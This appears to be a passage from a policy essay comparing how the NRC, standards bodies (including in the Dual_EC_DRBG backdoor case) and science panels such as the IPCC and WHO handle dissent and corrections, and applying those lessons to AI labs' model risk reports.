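| Screening | The programme's manager checks that the objection is eligible | 10 |
| Rapid resolution | The manager looks for a solution that both sides accept | 10 |
| Forming the panel | The agency appoints, as a rule, three experts | 10 |
| Panel report | The panel investigates and makes recommendations | 75 |
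| Decision | A senior official rules in writing and gives reasons | 30 |
| Appeal, if the employee files one | The agency's top staff official or the commissioners rule | 77 |

One panel member normally comes from the employee's list. The chair is a senior person, usually from a different office, and cannot be the employee's direct boss or that boss's superior. As far as possible, nobody on the panel helped to form the disputed position. The panel and the employee first agree on a short summary of the issues, which keeps the panel from answering an easier question than the employee asked. The panel is not supposed to consider the employee's motives or qualifications.

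The panel only advises. The head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, makes the decision, so the decision-maker is not fully independent of the office being challenged. But the official must explain the ruling in enough detail for an independent reader to follow it, and set dates for any follow-up work. The employee has 15 business days to appeal. Meanwhile, they must continue their assigned work, even if it is based on a decision they think is wrong.

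When the case closes, the agency keeps the filing, the panel's report and the decision in one file for 30 years. The employee can ask the agency to make the file public, with or without their name, but management makes the final decision. If the dispute concerns a document on its way to the commissioners, the file must go with it. If a document is open for public comment, the agency must also mention any public DPO about it in the official notice.

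### What the programme has achieved

Reviews have at least partly vindicated some dissenters but not others. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, objected in 1991 to the agency's handling of damaged tubes in steam generators. An expert advisory committee reviewed the dispute in 2000 and reported the next year that several of his concerns had merit. Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in 2013 that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected both his differing professional opinion (DPO) and his appeal, then published the case file so that outsiders could compare the two sides' reasoning.

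It is much harder to say how often the programme improves a decision. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reviewed both of the NRC's formal dissent processes and collected more than 400 concerns about them. The agency's tracking data confirmed that the processes were slow but could not be used to test the other concerns. Counting filings doesn't help much, because the number can fall either when managers listen earlier or when employees lose hope that filing will help. Senior staff told Harrison that the agency would keep the processes even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving employees a formal hearing.

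Many employees are reluctant to use that hearing. Only 15% of the NRC's workforce would be willing to raise a safety concern through a DPO, according to surveys cited in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*. The group campaigns for stricter nuclear safety and has long criticised the agency, but the surveys were of the NRC's own staff. The group's *Chillin' at the NRC* discusses another survey, in which nearly a fifth of the workforce expected a DPO to have negative repercussions.

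*Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (Government Executive, 2014) describes a survey of staff who had formally objected. Three quarters of participants reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought they had missed out on promotions. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. People who lose an argument may mistake an ordinary bad review for retaliation, and those with a grievance may be more likely to answer a survey. But the inspector general substantiated several of the claims about reviews, so at least some of the fear of retaliation was justified.

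The NRC later studied the problem and published the results in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). The study concluded that fear of reprisal might be keeping employees quiet, but that the data did not conclusively show that reprisal was pervasive. Dave Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, read the same study as proof of a "chilled work environment" (*NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, 2018). The study treats perception as no less important than reality, because a rumour that someone suffered for dissenting can silence colleagues even if it is false. If that is right, OpenAI's dismissals could have the effect the three researchers fear even if the company's account is accurate.

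The NRC accepted seven of the study's nine recommendations. One was to create a neutral process for investigating retaliation complaints, which the agency was still developing when it wrote its *Report to Congress on the Status of Addressing and Implementing the Recommendations* in 2019. It had a policy for handling such complaints by 2023. But improving the DPO process was still on the agenda when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) brought together former commissioners, managers and staff to discuss the agency's culture.

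### What a lab could copy

The NRC's timetable is too slow for an AI lab. Its goal of 135 business days is more than six months, and an appeal can extend the case to almost eleven. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so a ruling on one report would usually arrive after the next was published. A lab might need less time, because the panel's review takes up most of the NRC's schedule and a dispute about a model evaluation may involve far fewer documents than one about a reactor. A lab could give a panel of two or three people two weeks to examine an objection and its executives another week to answer it. If the panel needed longer, the lab could publish its risk judgment on time and state that an internal objection was still open.

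Labs could report internal objections without revealing sensitive information. The NRC also handles classified and commercially sensitive material, and it keeps some case files out of public view. A lab could do the same while publishing the number of objections, a sentence on the subject of each, and the outcome. The board and any outside reviewer would see the full file. Making objections visible may also encourage people to speak up. Harrison reports that the Food and Drug Administration attributed better survey results to making differing opinions more visible.

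Lawyers may warn that a file in which an employee calls a model dangerous would hurt the lab in court if the model later caused harm. This is a serious drawback, and it could lead a lab to discourage written dissent. But a lab that investigated the employee's objection and explained why it disagreed can more easily show that it acted reasonably and in good faith. The file mainly hurts a lab that ignored the objection or answered it badly.

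Labs would find it harder to copy the NRC's independence, because NRC staff assess reactors that other organisations own, while many lab employees hold shares in the company whose product they are judging. Letting the dissenter choose one panel member would help, as would adding an outsider bound by confidentiality. Appeals should go to someone other than the executives who approved the verdict. At Anthropic, the trust is an obvious candidate to hear them, because it already receives the internal criticism.

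The easiest improvement would be to require labs to reply to serious objections. Anthropic already collects objections and passes them to its board, so it would only have to attach a written answer to each serious one. It could also ask every objector and the executives what test result would change their minds, a question missing from the NRC's form. I expect there would be few frivolous filings, since the NRC has struggled to get people to file at all.

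None of this will work if employees think that objecting will end their careers, and a promise not to retaliate does little to reassure them when the company investigates itself. A lab could require its board, or a neutral investigator appointed by the board, to review any proposal to dismiss someone who recently filed an objection or spoke to an outside reviewer. The investigator could examine the confidential evidence and publish only a conclusion. OpenAI could have used such a review to support its account of the October dismissals without disclosing the sensitive information it said it was protecting.

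## Review deadlines and formal objections in standards bodies

The dissent procedures at intelligence agencies and the NRC start only when somebody objects. Standards bodies, which publish technical rules for everything from screw threads to encryption, have detailed procedures for answering objections and also review their documents on a schedule. The scheduled reviews happen without anyone having to accuse a colleague of a mistake. Even so, a US agency kept a suspect random-number generator in its standard for almost eight years after cryptographers publicly explained how someone could have rigged it.

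### Review by deadline

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, has for decades used a procedure called systematic review, which it describes in the OECD's *ISO Systematic Review (SR)*. If a committee has not reviewed one of its standards within five years, ISO automatically sends a ballot to all its members. Each member reports whether its country uses the standard, whether national regulations refer to it, and whether the text is still technically sound. The committee then decides whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the standard. If fewer than five countries use it, ISO proposes withdrawal.

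Many members ignored the ballots, so in May 2016 ISO made voting compulsory for the countries that participate in the relevant committee. Compulsory voting does not ensure that these countries consider their answers carefully. ISO concedes that a national body may give wrong answers if it consults too few users or the wrong ones, and it lets each body decide how to consult.

ISO (2026) announced that it will replace systematic review with "stability dates" in May 2027. A stability date is the date until which a committee expects a document to stay unchanged. Under the new joint rules of ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, the first stability date can be at most five years away (ISO/IEC, 2026). Each confirmation can set a new one up to 12 years later, and the rules don't limit the number of confirmations. Committees may still start a revision at any time, but a committee that has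 confirmed a standard once could leave it alone for 12 years, whereas the old rule forced a ballot every five.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American standards. ANSI (2025) requires them to revise, reaffirm or withdraw each standard within five years, or apply for an extension with a schedule of the remaining work. According to the American Nuclear Society, which writes standards for the nuclear industry, a first extension typically lasts three years and a second can add two more. No further extensions are available, and ANSI's approval expires automatically on its tenth anniversary.

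ANSI has a slower track for mature technology, with a review every ten years, but it excludes standards that concern health or safety. Even on this track, anyone with a direct interest can recommend a revision at any time. The organisation responsible must reply in writing within 60 days and may not dismiss the recommendation just because it lacks specific new wording. That last rule would be useful at a lab, where an engineer may see that a test is unsound long before anyone knows how to build a better one.

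### What happens if nobody acts

A review deadline matters most when the people responsible are busy or would prefer not to re-examine the standard. If they miss the deadline, the outcome depends on the body's default rule. The engineering association IEEE, for example, moves a standard to inactive status if nobody completes a revision within ten years.

| Type of document | Deadline | If nobody acts |
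|---|---|---|
| American National Standard (ANSI) | 5 years, or 10 with extensions | Approval expires |
| IEEE standard | 10 years | Standard becomes inactive |
| Publicly Available Specification (ISO/IEC) | 6 years at most | Automatic withdrawal, unless the committee converts it |
| International Standard (ISO/IEC, new rules) | Up to 5 years, then up to 12 after each confirmation | No fixed maximum lifetime |

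The ISO system makes it easy to confirm old standards. ISO still lists its standard for ALGOL 60, a programming language from 1960, as confirmed. This is harmless, because an outdated programming language endangers nobody and someone may still need the reference. Under its *Review of European Standards*, the European standards body CEN does not review standards that are identical to ISO ones. If ISO confirms its version, the European version counts as confirmed too, so two current standards can rest on one review. A system card that repeats the verdict of the last risk report has the same weakness.

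Suppose Heron's maker announces in March that the model has not crossed its threshold. If the verdict lapses in September, staff have to decide again, whereas they could preserve an open-ended verdict by doing nothing. But expiry needs a consequence. A company can keep using an American standard after ANSI's approval has expired, so losing approval may not matter much. A lab could set a harsher consequence by treating Heron as over the threshold once the verdict lapses. Staff would then have a strong incentive to reconfirm the verdict in time, and the easiest way is to copy the old reasoning. An expiry date can therefore force a decision without a new investigation, unless the lab also requires reviewers to run new tests or explain why the old ones are still good enough.

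Figures on how often scheduled reviews change anything are poor. ISO's account of systematic review reports that the process has kept its catalogue up to date and that its managers monitor response rates and punctuality, but not how many reviews led to a revision or how many confirmations later proved mistaken. The raw data is available in ISO's *International Standards in process*, which lists the standards that ISO publishes, confirms and withdraws each month.

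ASTM International, an American body that writes standards for materials and products, revised roughly two standards for every one it reapproved in 2015, if it issued about as many new standards that year as in 2023. Its *2015 Annual Report* counts more than 2,100 new and revised standards together, and nearly 1,000 reapproved ones. Its *2024 Annual Business Meeting* (2024) lists 152 new standards and 1,661 revised ones for 2023, out of 12,903 in force. So its committees do more than reapprove old texts. However, the count includes revisions that no deadline prompted, and a revision can be as small as a corrected reference.

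### Sustained opposition

Standards bodies also need a way to finish a document when some participants still disagree. ISO and the IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide whether an objection has enough support to count as sustained. If it doesn't, they record it and carry on. They must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection, but may carry on if they fail or if resolving it would upset the agreement on the rest of the document.

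Later drafts go to a vote of the national bodies. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. A country that votes no must give technical reasons, or its vote does not count. The committee has to respond to every comment and make "every attempt" to resolve the negative votes. By the final ballot, it can no longer make technical changes and files any comments for the next review. A country that notices a flaw then must either help defeat the whole document or wait for that review.

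ANSI gives individual objectors more rights. The organisation developing the standard must tell each objector in writing what it did about the objection and why. If the objection remains unresolved, the organisation must inform the objector of the right to appeal. It must also report the unresolved objection and its attempts to resolve it to everyone who votes on the standard, and they may then change their votes. The Energy Department had no such rights in 2002, when the CIA could put the department's objection about the aluminium tubes in a parenthesis and not answer it.

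Standards bodies limit what can be appealed. ANSI requires organisations to hear appeals about procedure, including complaints that a technical issue did not get a fair hearing, but lets each organisation decide whether to hear appeals on the technical question itself. At ISO, a national body has eight weeks to appeal against a committee's decision. It can cite a breach of the rules or a threat to safety, health or the environment, but an appeal over a draft must raise a question of principle or a danger to ISO's reputation. Work on the draft continues during an appeal, up to and including the final vote.

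ANSI also lets anyone who has a direct interest in a standard and is harmed by it request its withdrawal at any time after approval, for instance because it is contrary to the public interest. The organisation behind the standard has 30 days to respond. If it refuses, the requester can take the case to an ANSI board. The requester normally has to pay a fee and prove the harm.

### Rough consensus on the internet

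The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has no formal membership, and anyone can join its mailing lists and argue. It avoids voting and aims instead for "rough consensus", which Pete Resnick explained in RFC 7282 (2014). A working group has rough consensus when it has addressed every objection, even if it has not accommodated them all. To address an objection, the group has to understand it, weigh it and be able to explain why it does not justify a change.

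Resnick concludes from this that a hundred people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus, if the five have found a serious flaw that nobody has answered. There might also be rough consensus with only five in favour and a hundred against, if the hundred all repeat one objection that the group has already dealt with. This approach protects a lone expert and makes it pointless for a company to pack the meeting with its employees. It also gives a great deal of power to the chair, who decides whether the group has answered an objection.

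Under RFC 2026, which set out the IETF's process in 1996, participants can appeal that decision on the grounds that the group did not properly consider their views, or that it made a technical choice bad enough to put its work in serious jeopardy. The appeal goes first to the chair, then to the director responsible for that area of work, then to two higher boards. So the IETF will hear an appeal on the technical merits, which ANSI does not require.

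The IETF never edits a published standard. Readers can report errors, which the IETF lists publicly as errata. To change the substance of a standard, it publishes a new document with a new number that updates or replaces the old one, which stays available. Readers can therefore tell a correction from a change of mind, which is hard to do when a lab announces only its current judgment of a model's risk.

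RFC 2026 also called for the IETF's leadership to review any specification that had been stuck at an early stage for two years, and then to review it again every year. The IETF dropped this requirement in 2011 because the reviews were not happening. ISO kept its reviews going by automating the ballots and requiring members to vote, whereas the IETF relied on a small group of volunteers to remember them.

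### A generator with a possible back door

Encryption depends on numbers that an eavesdropper cannot predict. In June 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four methods for generating such numbers. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. The NSA both breaks foreign codes and protects American communications.

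The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply a point by a number to get another point, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number *s*, and each round has two steps:

1. It multiplies *P* by *s*. The horizontal coordinate of the result becomes the new secret number, *t*.
2. It multiplies *Q* by *t*, takes the horizontal coordinate of the result, removes 16 of its 256 bits, and outputs the rest.

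Suppose somebody knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. From one output, they can try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits to get a short list of candidates for the point *tQ*. They then multiply each candidate by *d*. For the right one, *d*(*tQ*) = *t*(*dQ*) = *tP*, and the horizontal coordinate of *tP* is the generator's next secret number. With that number, they can predict everything the generator will produce, including the keys that protect people's messages.

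Nobody could calculate *d* from the published points, but whoever chose them could easily have picked *d* first and used it to derive one point from the other. The NSA supplied the points, and the standard did not explain where *Q* came from.

### The objections

People working on the standard saw the problem early. Emails that became public after 2013 show that John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked in 2004 where *Q* came from. A colleague in industry replied that *Q* was in essence a public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had rejected generating *Q* in a way that others could check, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. In 2005 Daniel Brown and Scott Vanstone of the cryptography company Certicom applied for a patent that described the back door and ways to avoid it.

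In early 2006, Kristian Gjøsteen in Norway, and Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in the Netherlands, showed that the output of the Dual_EC_DRBG generator was measurably different from random numbers because the generator removed too few bits. Removing more would have fixed this and made the generator's back door harder to use, but NIST published the standard without the change.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the back door at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They had tested it by choosing their own *Q*, so that they knew *d*, and found that 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's secret number. They were careful not to accuse NIST of planting a back door, and said they did not know whether the designer knew about the problem. That November the security writer Bruce Schneier advised readers not to use the generator under any circumstances.

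NIST kept the generator, with the same points, when it reissued the standard in January 2012. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, working with the *Guardian* and ProPublica, reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The *Times* wrote that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Within days NIST reopened the standard for public comment and strongly recommended against using the generator. It removed the generator from a draft in April 2014 and from the final standard in June 2015.

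### Why they did not force a review

The objectors could show only that the designer might know *d*, not that anyone did, and NIST treated this as a reason for caution by users rather than a defect in the standard. An appendix explained how to generate a fresh *Q*, but products had to use the NSA's points to qualify for government certification. NIST's approach wrongly put the burden of proof on outsiders, who had no way to meet it. The designer could easily have removed most of the suspicion by deriving *Q* from a published formula. A lab's critics are often in the same position as the objectors. They can explain how a model might have a hidden ability, but only the lab can run the tests that would settle whether it does.

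The security company RSA had made the generator the default in a widely used software library in 2004. Many experts had assumed that nobody would use it, because it was also slow and people could choose any of the other three methods. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products, and said that after the concerns of 2007 it had "continued to rely upon NIST as the arbiter of that discussion". NIST's failure to act thus reassured RSA, which might otherwise have examined the generator more closely.

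The weakness also benefited people other than its designer. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper Networks disclosed that intruders had tampered with the software in its firewalls. Researchers found that somebody had replaced the generator's *Q* with a different one, presumably to read the traffic themselves.

Formal procedure did not help much either. ISO and the IEC adopted the generator in 2005, and a committee accredited by ANSI included it in a parallel standard for the banking industry, published in 2007. A duty to answer objections does little good when the only people who know the answer won't give it. Confidential meetings make this worse. Under the current ISO/IEC rules, participants may not comment publicly on positions that others took in a meeting. That probably makes people more candid with each other, but an outside expert may never hear about an awkward question that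 went unanswered.

An outside panel that examined the affair for NIST in 2014 concluded that NIST had depended too much on the NSA's expertise. The panel recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice for itself and reject it when necessary.

### What NIST changed

In 2016, NIST published a new account of how it develops cryptographic standards. It committed to being more open about comments on its drafts and about the NSA's role, and to regularly reviewing its existing publications. A review board now examines its cryptographic publications roughly every five years.

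Regular review alone would probably not have led NIST to remove the generator. A five-year review of the June 2006 standard would have been due in June 2011, and NIST did revise the standard soon after that, but it kept the generator. A duty to publish a reasoned reply to Shumow and Ferguson might have worked better. NIST would have had to explain in writing how the NSA had chosen *Q*, or admit that it could not verify this. Either answer would have given companies like RSA information they could act on.

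### Speed and capture

These procedures are far too slow for AI labs to copy directly. An ISO draft that goes through every stage spends at least eight weeks with the committee, 12 weeks in the first vote and six in the second. That adds up to at least half a year, not counting the time needed to answer comments, and a whole project may take three years. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and labs release new models every few weeks. A review that starts when a model is released could easily end after that model has been replaced.

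Some of the delay comes from consulting dozens of countries, which a lab does not have to do. A warning can also be much faster than a revision. In September 2013, NIST advised people to stop using the generator within a week of the newspaper reports, although the final standard took another 21 months. It could have issued a similar warning in 2007. When a published verdict draws a serious objection, a lab could attach a notice to it the same week and take longer to decide whether to change the verdict.

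Domination by one group of participants is harder to fix. ANSI's traditional test of balance limits any single interest, such as manufacturers, to a third of the votes on a safety standard. Consultants normally count as part of whatever interest pays them. But nobody checks whether one group dominated the process unless an interested party complains in writing. A lab that assesses its own model would fail the one-third test, because the manufacturer holds every vote.

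Adding outsiders to a lab's review panel would improve the vote count, but counting votes would not have revealed the NSA's influence. The NSA prevailed because it had designed the random number generator and the other participants deferred to its expertise. Outsiders on a lab's panel would be just as likely to defer if they could see only the tests the lab had chosen to run.

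## How science advisory panels correct themselves

Science advisory panels have a task closer to a lab's than standards bodies do, because they judge how large a danger is and publish the judgment under one name, while standards bodies mostly decide what people should do. Two of the best-known panels have had to take back a judgment. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, took almost three years to withdraw a plainly false claim about Himalayan glaciers. The World Health Organization (WHO) stated that COVID-19 was not airborne, and did not use the word "airborne" in its own advice until 21 months later. The IPCC had copied an error, while the WHO had made a judgment that many experts shared, and a procedure that corrects one kind of mistake well can be useless for the other.

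### Getting many experts to sign one text

More than a thousand volunteer scientists write and review an IPCC assessment, according to *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by the InterAcademy Council, a group of national science academies. Outside experts comment on the first full draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. At least two review editors per chapter check that the authors deal with the comments, but the lead authors have the final say. Government representatives then negotiate the summary for policymakers line by line, often through the last night of the meeting. The scientists can reject changes that contradict the underlying report.

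The IPCC's rules require it to try its best to reach consensus. If it fails, it must explain the differing views and, on request, record them. Scientific disagreements belong in the scientific document. In practice, lead authors decide which views to mention, and some people told the InterAcademy Council that authors leave out views they don't share.

### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

In April 2007 the IPCC published the second volume of its Fourth Assessment Report, on the effects of climate change. The chapter on Asia called the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. According to the next sentence, however, their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by that year, which is an 80% loss, not complete disappearance. Their actual area was about 33,000 square kilometres.

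*Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley, Kargel and colleagues, 2010) traced the 2035 date to a report by the campaign group WWF. WWF had taken the date from a magazine story about an unpublished study, which did not contain it. The area figures seem to come from a 1996 paper about glaciers worldwide, which gave the year as 2350. The 2035 claim would have required the Himalayan glaciers to melt 25 times as fast as they did between 1960 and 1999.

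In *Anatomy of IPCC's Mistake on Himalayan Glaciers and Year 2035*, Banerjee and Collins (2010) say they think the IPCC's authors copied the paragraph on Himalayan glaciers from *Down to Earth*, an Indian environmental magazine. The IPCC's table of glaciers repeats an arithmetic error from that magazine, which divided one glacier's retreat by 21 years instead of 121 and got 135 metres a year instead of 23. WWF, which the IPCC cited, had the correct figure. Banerjee and Collins suggest that an IPCC author added the WWF citation later, after a reviewer complained that the section had only one reference, though they admit this is speculation.

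Reviewers had several chances to stop the claim. Six experts read the first draft of the section, and none criticised it. On the second draft, David Saltz of Ben Gurion University asked how the glaciers could disappear and still cover 100,000 square kilometres. The authors noted "Missed to clarify this one" and left the text unchanged. Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University pointed to research suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The authors replied that they could not get hold of the papers. Georg Kaser, a glaciologist who worked on the first volume, told AFP that he had warned colleagues about the mistake in late 2006, months before publication (*In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast*, 2010).

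The IPCC already required authors to document a response to every comment, which is more than Anthropic or OpenAI promises its staff. The responses did little good because nobody checked them against the text. Banerjee and Collins found eight comments on one section of the assessment that the authors said had led to revisions, but in five of those cases the final text had not changed. The authors were also overloaded. Their chapter drew more than 1,500 of the assessment's 90,000 comments. A lab that promises written answers to internal objections therefore needs someone to confirm that each promised change was made.

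### How the IPCC withdrew it

In November 2009 an Indian glaciologist, V. K. Raina, published research indicating that the glaciers would need more than 300 years to melt substantially. The IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science", according to Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate* (2011). The *Sunday Times* reported the IPCC's error in January 2010, and the panel's leaders published a statement on January 20 (IPCC, 2010). They regretted that the panel's authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence, called the estimates "poorly substantiated", and stressed that the panel's broader conclusion about shrinking glaciers was sound.

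The InterAcademy Council criticised this statement for not making clear whether there had been an error or whether the IPCC would issue a correction. It also considered the statement more than a month late. The IPCC's leaders blamed a vacant communications post and poor contact with the teams behind the 2007 report, which had disbanded. A lab could have the same problem if the people who assessed a model have left or moved to the next model by the time someone finds a mistake.

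The council recommended that review editors use their full authority and pick out the most serious comments for authors to answer in detail. It also noted that the editors were not independent, because the co-chairs responsible for each volume appointed them. The council criticized the second volume for attaching "high confidence" to statements too vague to refute, such as a forecast of more health risks from heatwaves that gave no date or amount of warming. A lab that rates a risk "very low" without saying what period the rating covers, or what probability "very low" means, has also made a claim that nobody can refute.

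A year after the scandal, Carbon Brief reported that intense scrutiny had found no other substantial error in the report. By then, polls showed that public confidence in climate science had fallen in the United States and Britain. Hacked emails between climate scientists had become public two months before the scandal, however, and their effect cannot be separated from that of the glacier error in the polls.

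### The error protocol

The IPCC's leaders were already discussing a procedure for errors in May 2010, before the council reported, as a proposal by the IPCC (2010) chairman records. The panel adopted it a year later and amended it in 2013. For a claimed error in a chapter, the IPCC (2011) protocol works as follows:

1. The IPCC's secretariat logs the claim and passes it to the current co-chairs of the working group responsible.
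2. The co-chairs and the group's elected bureau decide whether to act. They can close the case at this point only if they all agree that it needs no action.
3. If the chapter's original lead authors accept that they made an error, they draft a correction, with outside experts if necessary, and the bureau approves it.
4. If the authors deny the error, they must explain why in writing. The co-chairs have two months to appoint a small review group, which has two months to answer.
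5. If that group finds an error and the authors still disagree, the IPCC's chair has two months to appoint at least three experts who had no part in the chapter. They also have two months.
6. If the authors still won't agree to a correction, the chair publishes a "Contested Erratum" describing the claimed error and explaining that the panel cannot settle it until a later assessment.

The last step prevents a stalemate from leaving the original text unmarked, which is what happened with Dual_EC_DRBG. Authors can delay a correction, but they can't keep a well-supported challenge off the public record. The current leaders run the process, not the people who signed the old text. Labs could adopt both features with shorter deadlines, since the time limits for a fully disputed claim add up to eight months, not counting steps with no limit.

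The IPCC keeps its list of error claims private and publishes only the corrections, so outsiders cannot tell how many claims it has rejected or whether it had good reasons.

A more serious limitation for labs is that the protocol covers only errors of fact or accuracy that authors could have avoided with the information they had. Nobody can use it to bring in later discoveries, reinterpret the evidence or dispute the authors' opinion, and the IPCC (2024) repeats this restriction in its current fact sheet. In the Heron example, the protocol would cover the software fault that cut the model off from ten test networks, but not the security staff's later conclusion that the simulated networks were harder than real ones. The IPCC has good reason for this rule, because critics could otherwise reopen every contested sentence, and a new assessment will eventually consider the new evidence. But most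 of what a lab learns about a model after release is new evidence, which the protocol would exclude.

### "COVID-19 is NOT airborne"

The WHO made the kind of mistake that the IPCC's protocol rules out. On March 28, 2020, it tweeted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne", adding that the virus spread mainly through droplets from coughs, sneezes and speech. Droplets soon fall to the ground, while smaller particles called aerosols can float and build up in a closed room. Keeping a distance protects people from droplets, but they need ventilation and close-fitting respirator masks against aerosols.

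There was already evidence against the tweet. Earlier in March, 61 people, one of them with symptoms, had attended a choir rehearsal in Washington State, and investigators later counted 53 confirmed or probable cases. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* explains that speaking and singing produce few droplets but many aerosols. The virus could also survive in the air for hours. Yet the WHO's expert group on infection control gave this kind of evidence only limited attention throughout 2020.

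In early April 2020, a group of 36 scientists led by Lidia Morawska, an aerosol physicist, appealed directly to the WHO. In July, 239 scientists in 32 countries published an open letter. The WHO initially called their evidence unconvincing, according to *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*. But three days after the letter, it conceded in a scientific brief that it could not rule out short-range aerosol transmission (Lustig Vijay (2020), in *WHO Concedes Airborne Transmission of SARS-CoV-2*). In spring 2021 it told the public that aerosols could carry the virus further than a metre in crowded or poorly ventilated rooms, and in December it added the word "airborne" to that advice. Soumya Swaminathan, its departing chief scientist, said in November 2022 that the WHO should have done this much earlier.

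### Why the WHO took so long

In *Why Did It Take the World Health Organization So Long to Acknowledge* (Sandman, 2022), originally an email to a journalist, risk communication consultant Peter Sandman offers several explanations for the WHO's delay. He thinks the WHO sees its job as certifying what most experts believe, so it is bound to lag when knowledge changes quickly. He also thinks it was reluctant to admit mistakes and feared looking alarmist again, since critics had accused it of exaggerating the 2009 swine flu pandemic. His wife, Jody Lanard, had drafted six guidelines for the WHO on communicating during outbreaks. In 2005, its member states adopted five of them but rejected the one about acknowledging errors and apologising for them.

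Linsey Marr, an aerosol scientist, described lock-in at the WHO. She told IFLScience that by mid-2020 the organization did not want to acknowledge that COVID-19 was airborne "because they didn't initially".

Others point to how the experts weighed evidence. Most members of the WHO's group were hospital clinicians trained in evidence-based medicine, which gives little weight to laboratory and engineering studies of how a virus could travel. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* attributes the delay to such differences between disciplines and to a burden of proof that fell on those warning of danger. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*, trace the resistance to the rise of germ theory. When it replaced the belief that bad air causes disease, doctors came to regard most claims of airborne infection as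 superstition, and the suspicion persisted for a century.

Lock-in cannot explain why the WHO was originally wrong, because in March 2020 it had little to retract. Disciplinary habits can explain both the original statement and some of the delay in correcting it. But a uniformly high standard of proof can't fully explain them, because the experts did not apply that standard to their own position, as Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues show in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*. When members of the group published a defence of the droplet theory, they cited infections within one family, a single hospital case in which air samples had tested negative, and one flight on which nobody caught the virus. A critic replied that they had also confused a lack of evidence for aerosol transmission with evidence against it.

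In the model of the bar, the droplet theory led the WHO's experts to a low *p*, the cost of respirators and ventilation made *C* substantial, and the capitalised "FACT" raised *R*. The public evidence is strongest for the low *p*, because anyone can check who sat on the group and what they cited. Marr and Sandman were inferring motives from outside the WHO. They may be right, but it would take meeting minutes or emails from the WHO to show that anyone there held on to the old position to protect the organisation's credibility.

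The glacier chapter had a similar weakness. Kaser complained that its authors might have been good hydrologists or botanists but knew nothing about glaciers. In both cases, people with the right expertise had offered to help but were not in the group that wrote the text. A lab's biologists, when assessing a model's biological risks, may likewise miss what a security engineer would notice about its safeguards.

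The WHO also made its revisions hard to see. Sandman notes that it changed a web page without marking what was new, so readers could tell only from the date that the page had changed.

### How panels publish minority views

The tweet did not show whether any member of the WHO's group doubted the droplet theory in March 2020. Some panels have rules that make such doubts visible.

| Panel | What happens to a minority view | What starts a reassessment |
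|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Authors describe it in the text, largely at their discretion | The next assessment, or a claim of factual error |
| US National Academies | The dissenting member can publish a statement in the report | A new study, usually at a government agency's request |
| European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) | EFSA must publish it with the panel's opinion | A request from EU institutions or member states, or EFSA's own initiative |
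| International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) | The text can summarise other interpretations | Nominations, which an advisory group ranks |
| International AI Safety Report | Authors describe it in the text | The next edition, or an interim update |

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, aim for unanimous reports, and dissents are rare. In a 2002 report on fuel economy, the majority estimated that making cars lighter and smaller had led to between 1,300 and 2,600 extra road deaths in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, argued in an appendix that the evidence did not support such an estimate. They limited their dissent to safety, so readers could see that the committee agreed on the rest of the report.

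The EU law that created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) requires it to publish minority opinions. In 2010, EFSA's experts reviewed bisphenol A, a chemical used in food packaging, and kept the safe daily intake at 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. One member agreed that the new studies could not support a different number but thought they raised enough doubt to make the limit temporary. EFSA cut the limit to 4 micrograms in 2015 and called it temporary, then cut it by a factor of 20,000 in 2023. The dissent probably didn't cause these changes, which followed new studies and methods, but because it was published, readers could learn in 2010 that the limit might change and why.

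When EFSA and another EU agency disagree on a substantive scientific point, the same law requires them to either resolve the disagreement or publish a joint document explaining it. The European Medicines Agency objected to the method behind EFSA's 2023 limit on bisphenol A, and the two agencies published such a document. A lab and a reviewer could do the same when they reach different verdicts on a model, so that readers don't have to compare two long reports.

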